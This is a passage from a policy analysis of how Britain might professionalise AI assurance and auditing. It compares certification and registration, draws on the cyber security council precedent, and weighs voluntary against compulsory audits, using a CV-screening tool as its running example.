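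Still, Singapore had evidence from real systems within about four months, while the consortium's first outputs will take a year and may not have been tried with a client by then. Before June 2027, the consortium could borrow Singapore's method by asking a few British auditors to use its draft skills framework and list of information requirements on real tools, and inviting a foreign firm to repeat some of the tests. If the results differed, the working group would learn which differences in method it has to resolve before a foreign buyer can rely on a British report.

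## From a voluntary scheme to a recognised profession

One of the consortium's working groups has to look beyond June 2027. BCS has asked it to consider what being an AI assurance professional will mean in five years, how the profession could grow in Britain and abroad, and how it could become "formally recognised". The group must also weigh certification against registration, and consider whether the profession includes in-house assessors as well as third-party ones. By the end of the first year it should produce a vision paper and recommendations, which will not be binding on ministers, employers or professional bodies.

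BCS does not define formal recognition, and British professions have several kinds:

| Kind of recognition | British example | What it would mean for someone auditing the CV-screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary register | BCS's Register of Technology Professionals | Anyone may do the audit. Being on the register is a selling point |
| Royal charter for a professional body | UK Cyber Security Council | Only the chartered body may award its titles, but people without them may still do the audit |
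| Title protected by law | Architect | People who are not registered may do the audit but may not use the title |
| Work reserved by law | Auditing large companies' accounts | People who are not registered may not do the audit |

Even reserving assurance work by law only restricts who may do it. Large companies hire auditors because a separate rule requires them to have their accounts audited. New York City requires audits of hiring tools but doesn't require the auditor to hold a credential. BCS has campaigned for compulsory registration of AI practitioners, which would limit who could check the CV-screening tool but would not require anyone to have it checked.

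### Who would want a certificate?

techUK expects professional certification to start with AI auditing, as the UK government had suggested. Even there, an examiner would first have to settle what the word "audit" means. Some people interviewed for *Going pro?*, the discussion paper on professionalising AI assurance, had worked in fields such as finance and objected to any loose use of the term. Others found it a handy label for whatever they sold to clients.

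The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology held their 15 interviews between November 2024 and February 2025. Nearly all the interviewees favoured some form of certification or accreditation, but they disagreed about who should award it, and many nominated their own organisation. Because the sample was so small and most interviewees had a stake in the outcome, the study is more useful for identifying problems than for estimating how common they are.

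The best assessors may not bother to get certified. An interviewee said that many experienced people "don't need another certification". If only newcomers sign up, an employer could reasonably take the certificate as a sign of inexperience. Another interviewee proposed separate layers of certification for newcomers and people already in the field. The working group could achieve much the same by recommending both options on its list, with registration for people who can show good past work and a certificate for those who can't yet.

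In-house assessors know a company's systems better than outsiders do, and BCS expects more companies to create such roles. One interviewee suggested that in-house assessors do a technical audit first, and that an outsider then check whether the system meets the relevant rules or standards. But the same credential may not suit both. If both held it, the developer of the CV-screening tool could advertise that a "registered AI auditor" had approved the tool without mentioning that the auditor was its own employee. The code of ethics could prevent this by requiring every report to name the assessor's employer.

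The Ada Lovelace Institute also defines "third-party" more strictly than the government does, reserving it for assessors who have no contract with the organisation they assess. By that definition, an outside auditor hired by the developer is a second party. The working group will need to choose a definition before it can recommend who belongs in the profession.

### The precedent in cyber security

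The UK government described the UK Cyber Security Council in its roadmap as an example of how to professionalise a technical field. The plan for such a body dates back to the National Cyber Security Strategy for 2016 to 2021. The Council received its royal charter in 2022, according to its chief operating officer, Vanessa Henneker, in *Tackling the Cyber Skills Gap*.

The Council publishes one national standard for competence and ethics, and adapts it to each branch of the work. It awards four titles: Associate, Practitioner, Principal and Chartered. Organisations it licenses have assessed most applicants. Warwick CIM's *Professionalisation and Inclusion* describes a framework with 15 specialisms, and Henneker writes that people can register in eight. The entry-level title came last. *UK cyber council launches title for first-time entrants* (Salivio, 2026) reported that the Council opened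 it to general applications only in April 2026. The AI consortium also wants a clear way in for beginners, so it should try to avoid a similar delay.

By the end of 2025 the register listed 1,000 people. DSIT's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* (2025) puts the whole cyber workforce at about 143,000, so more than three years after the charter, about 0.7% had registered. The same share of the 12,572 people who worked in AI assurance in 2024 would be about 88. An employer that insisted on a registered auditor for its CV-screening tool might have trouble finding one available.

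The register is growing quickly from this small base. The UK Cyber Security Council's *Trustee Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 March 2025* (2025) records 386 new registrations, 67% more than in the year before. But government subsidies may have created much of the demand. A DSIT fund helped 110 people with the cost of registering, and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, helped another 196. If all 306 were among the year's new registrants, the state subsidised 79% of new registrations.

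There is little public evidence that employers ask for the Council's titles. Corporate membership beat its target by nearly 50% in 2024–25, but a company can be a member without requiring its staff or suppliers to register. The trustees' plans for the following year still included identifying "the value and impact" of the titles. Employers could already ask for older private certificates, such as those from ISC2, one of the Council's licensed bodies. AI assurance has fewer established certificates, so a new one would have less competition, but employers are also less used to asking for any.

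The Council also depends on public money. Registration brought in £223,490 of its £1.51 million income in 2024–25, or about 15%, and most of the rest was a grant from DSIT. A new three-year grant provides up to £1 million in 2025–26 and less each year after. The trustees hope that commercial income will fill the gap, but they reported a "material uncertainty" about whether it will grow fast enough. If the AI consortium recommends a register, it should also say who will pay for it until fees cover the cost.

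The Council now wants registration to be compulsory for everyone in cyber security. In January 2026 The Cyber Scheme (2026), which assesses applicants under licence from the Council, asked MPs to write the titles into the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Its amendments used the phrase "have regard to", which normally means an organisation must consider something but can decide against it. The Cyber Scheme would gain business from this, but its request still suggests that people who have run a voluntary scheme for several years think it needs Parliament's help.

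### Who buys assurance when no law requires it?

techUK argues that the market already wants AI assurance. It reports that investors ask for evidence of assurance before they put money into a company, that insurers take it into account when they decide on cover, and that buyers are starting to write AI governance into contracts. All of this is plausible, but techUK gave no figures when it made the argument at the consortium's launch, and it represents firms that sell assurance.

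The evidence is strongest for procurement. An interviewee from a multinational consulting firm told the Ada Lovelace Institute that the firm had asked another company to get certified. The process was "very intensive", but afterwards the company could also work with the firm's competitors. Unlike a large customer, a small employer usually can't make that kind of demand.

Banks are a good test because they are large, cautious and closely regulated. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is its fourth survey of the subject with the Financial Conduct Authority. The survey found third-party AI in 53% of high-materiality systems, those that matter most to the business (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). In the 2024 survey, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely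 because they had bought it from other companies.

These firms clearly need assurance, but they may not pay for it. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model can hire an independent assessor, test the model itself, or take the cheapest option and accept the vendor's word that it works. The 53% figure measures how often banks face this choice in the systems that matter most, but not how often they hire an assessor.

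Some demand that looks voluntary also comes from regulation. One of the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees said that assessors found a lot of work in banking, healthcare and manufacturing, where companies already have strict regulators. The interviewee thought large companies would want assurance even where no law required it, but included fines and exclusion from the EU market among the companies' reasons. Recruitment software has no regulator of its own, so its developers face less of this pressure.

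Public opinion may not help much either, because people who assume a product has already been checked have no reason to ask for a check. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites a British poll in which more than half of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must be certified before they go on sale.

Another interviewee claimed that audited AI performs better, which would give developers a selfish reason to pay for audits. But the paper includes no data to support this, and any difference may arise because careful developers are more likely both to build good tools and to have them audited.

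### Why the worst tools may go unaudited

A developer considering a voluntary audit will ask what it stands to gain. Suppose an audit of a CV-screening tool costs £20,000. A clean report brings in £40,000 of extra profit, and a bad one costs £50,000 in repairs and lost customers. The developer has a rough idea of how good its tool is. These numbers are invented:

| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
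|---|---|---|
| Chance of a clean report | 95% | 40% |
| Expected profit from a clean report | £38,000 | £16,000 |
| Expected loss from a bad report | £2,500 | £30,000 |
| Cost of the audit | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Overall | Gains £15,500 | Loses £34,000 |

Careful developers buy audits, but applicants would benefit far more from audits of tools made by careless developers, who do not buy them. Better training for auditors would not change this, and might make careless developers keener to avoid audits, since skilled auditors are more likely to find faults.

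Defenders of a voluntary market can reasonably reply that once careful developers have audits, buyers can treat a missing audit as a warning. Developers of average tools then need audits to avoid being taken for the worst, and eventually only developers of the worst tools go without. This works only if buyers notice that an audit is missing and know what it would have shown, but more than a third of the business leaders in DSIT's 2024 survey had never heard of a bias audit.

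The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees named regulation and market forces as the main drivers of professionalisation, but most thought it risky to count on regulation while governments were deregulating. The institute warned that market demand might be too weak or scattered to support a profession, and two interviewees thought companies had too little incentive to adopt assurance without regulation and liability rules.

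Several of the study's seven recommendations are meant to strengthen demand without a new law. Governments could subsidise assurance for small firms and encourage buyers to ask suppliers for audit reports. The study also recommends public support for training, standards for particular uses of AI, and a professional culture strong enough to resist commercial pressure.

The study also recommends showing clients how assurance serves their business as well as the public. That works when the two interests coincide. If the CV-screening tool rejects so many good candidates that the employer can't fill its vacancies, the employer will pay to find out why. But if the tool unfairly rejects disabled applicants and plenty of other good people apply, the employer may fill every job and never notice a problem. The study says assessors should also cover risks that won't affect a client's short-term success,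 but the client still decides what to pay for.

### Should audits become compulsory?

The best argument for starting with a voluntary scheme is that a legal duty needs competent people to carry it out. Britain had only 84 specialist AI assurance firms in 2024. If Parliament required annual bias audits of every hiring tool from next year, many employers would have to use whichever auditor was available, and some would look for the quickest and cheapest report that satisfied the law.

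A hasty law could also require the wrong test. New York's rules require a particular ratio for comparing groups, which several interviewees thought was a poor guide to the risks. One pointed out that the ratio ignores accuracy, so a tool that rejected good candidates from every group at random could pass. Another worried about the EU's Digital Services Act, which makes the largest online platforms pay for independent audits. This person said the requirements were so demanding that most of the work had gone to the four biggest accountancy firms. Such a market would make it harder to build a profession open to small firms.

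A legal duty also needs enforcement. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that student investigators checked 391 employers after New York's law took effect and found that only 18 had published an audit report. The law lets employers decide for themselves whether it covers their software, so the others had not necessarily broken it, but outsiders cannot tell which of them decided honestly.

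The history of accountancy offers some support for building the profession first. Chartered accountants in England and Wales received their royal charter in 1880. Parliament made audits compulsory for companies in general in 1900, and did not require most auditors to hold a professional qualification until the late 1940s. The profession had decades to improve before the law depended on it, but AI is changing too fast to wait that long.

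The argument for a duty is that a voluntary scheme misses the firms that most need scrutiny. The Ada Lovelace Institute uses car safety to show how the market can lead. A Volvo engineer designed the three-point seat belt in 1959, the company let rivals use the patent, and governments later made belts compulsory. But even with belts in cars, only about 40% of British drivers and front-seat passengers wore them before the law required it in 1983, and more than 90% did afterwards. The institute also mentions Volkswagen, which programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and emit less during it. A company willing to do that would be unlikely to volunteer for a thorough audit.

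A duty could also help create the profession. One interviewee, who works in AI auditing, wanted annual audits to become compulsory in 2027, about two years after the interviews. With that notice, students would have known that jobs were coming, and firms could have hired and trained people with less risk. The consortium is asking people to invest in new skills without any such promise. The interviewee would presumably have gained from the proposal, but giving notice is a sensible way to deal with a shortage of auditors.

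### Illinois and Britain

In July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the first American state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI models. The audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Auditors therefore have more than a year to prepare, knowing that developers will have to hire them.

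The law covers few companies, so a shortage of auditors matters less than it would if every employer needed one. But its narrow scope also means it would not help someone whom a CV-screening tool had unfairly rejected, unless the tool's developer also built frontier models. The British consortium's assessors could work on ordinary business software, but no company has to hire them.

Britain has no general AI law. Regulators such as the ICO apply existing law to AI within their own fields. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, but by July 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute was describing the proposed AI bill as "on uncertain footing". As of early December 2026, no government bill requiring independent AI audits appears to be before Parliament.

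As a middle course between a purely voluntary scheme and a duty on everyone, the working group could recommend compulsory audits only for uses of AI that can seriously harm people, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and only once Britain has enough registered assessors. A fixed start date would give firms more certainty, because a government that wanted to avoid the duty could keep saying there were too few assessors. BCS does not mention compulsory audits in its instructions to the group, but it does ask how to increase adoption, which leaves room to consider them.

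### A larger role for the AI Security Institute

The government could also create demand without a new law by acting as a customer. In November 2026 Cavanaugh and Camilleri argued that the AI Security Institute should help it do so. The institute relies on developers' goodwill to test new models, and in September the White House asked American companies to withhold their new models until US agencies had reviewed them. Access resumed after 17 days, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that the institute could no longer take access for granted and should make itself useful in other ways.

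They want the institute to support British assurance firms. Inspect, its free software for testing AI models, could become the industry's standard tool, so new firms would not have to build their own. The institute could also help define what the government should require when it buys assurance for sensitive systems, such as those in power stations. UKAS would then certify the firms that met the requirements, and public bodies could choose from a list of those firms.

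This would help with the shortage of standards that has held back accreditation of assurance firms. If the institute wrote clear requirements for one kind of work, UKAS could check firms against them. Firms that won public contracts could also show the certificate to private customers.

But the institute's expertise may not transfer well. Its staff know how to test whether a frontier model can help someone build a weapon, but judging whether a recruiter's software is lawful requires different skills. Inspect could help an auditor run thousands of test CVs through a tool based on a language model, though the auditor would still need to know how large a gap between groups is acceptable. The government has already paid NPL to develop ways of measuring AI, so the two bodies could duplicate each other's work.

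Cavanaugh and Camilleri recognise that the institute's technical staff are its most important asset and that it must not overstretch them. They also accept that ministers would have to widen its remit. Testing ordinary commercial AI would leave its staff less time for frontier models, which few other public bodies can test. It would make more sense for the institute to share its software and advise on requirements than to assess CV-screening tools itself.

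Public bodies could use their buying power without waiting for the institute. In cyber security, the government has agreed to pay for its own specialists to register with the Council. It could do the same for the staff who check AI in government departments, and require a registered assessor when a department buys a system that makes important decisions about people. With perhaps 88 people on the register, the government would have to start with a few contracts, but these would give registered assessors paid work before any law required their use.
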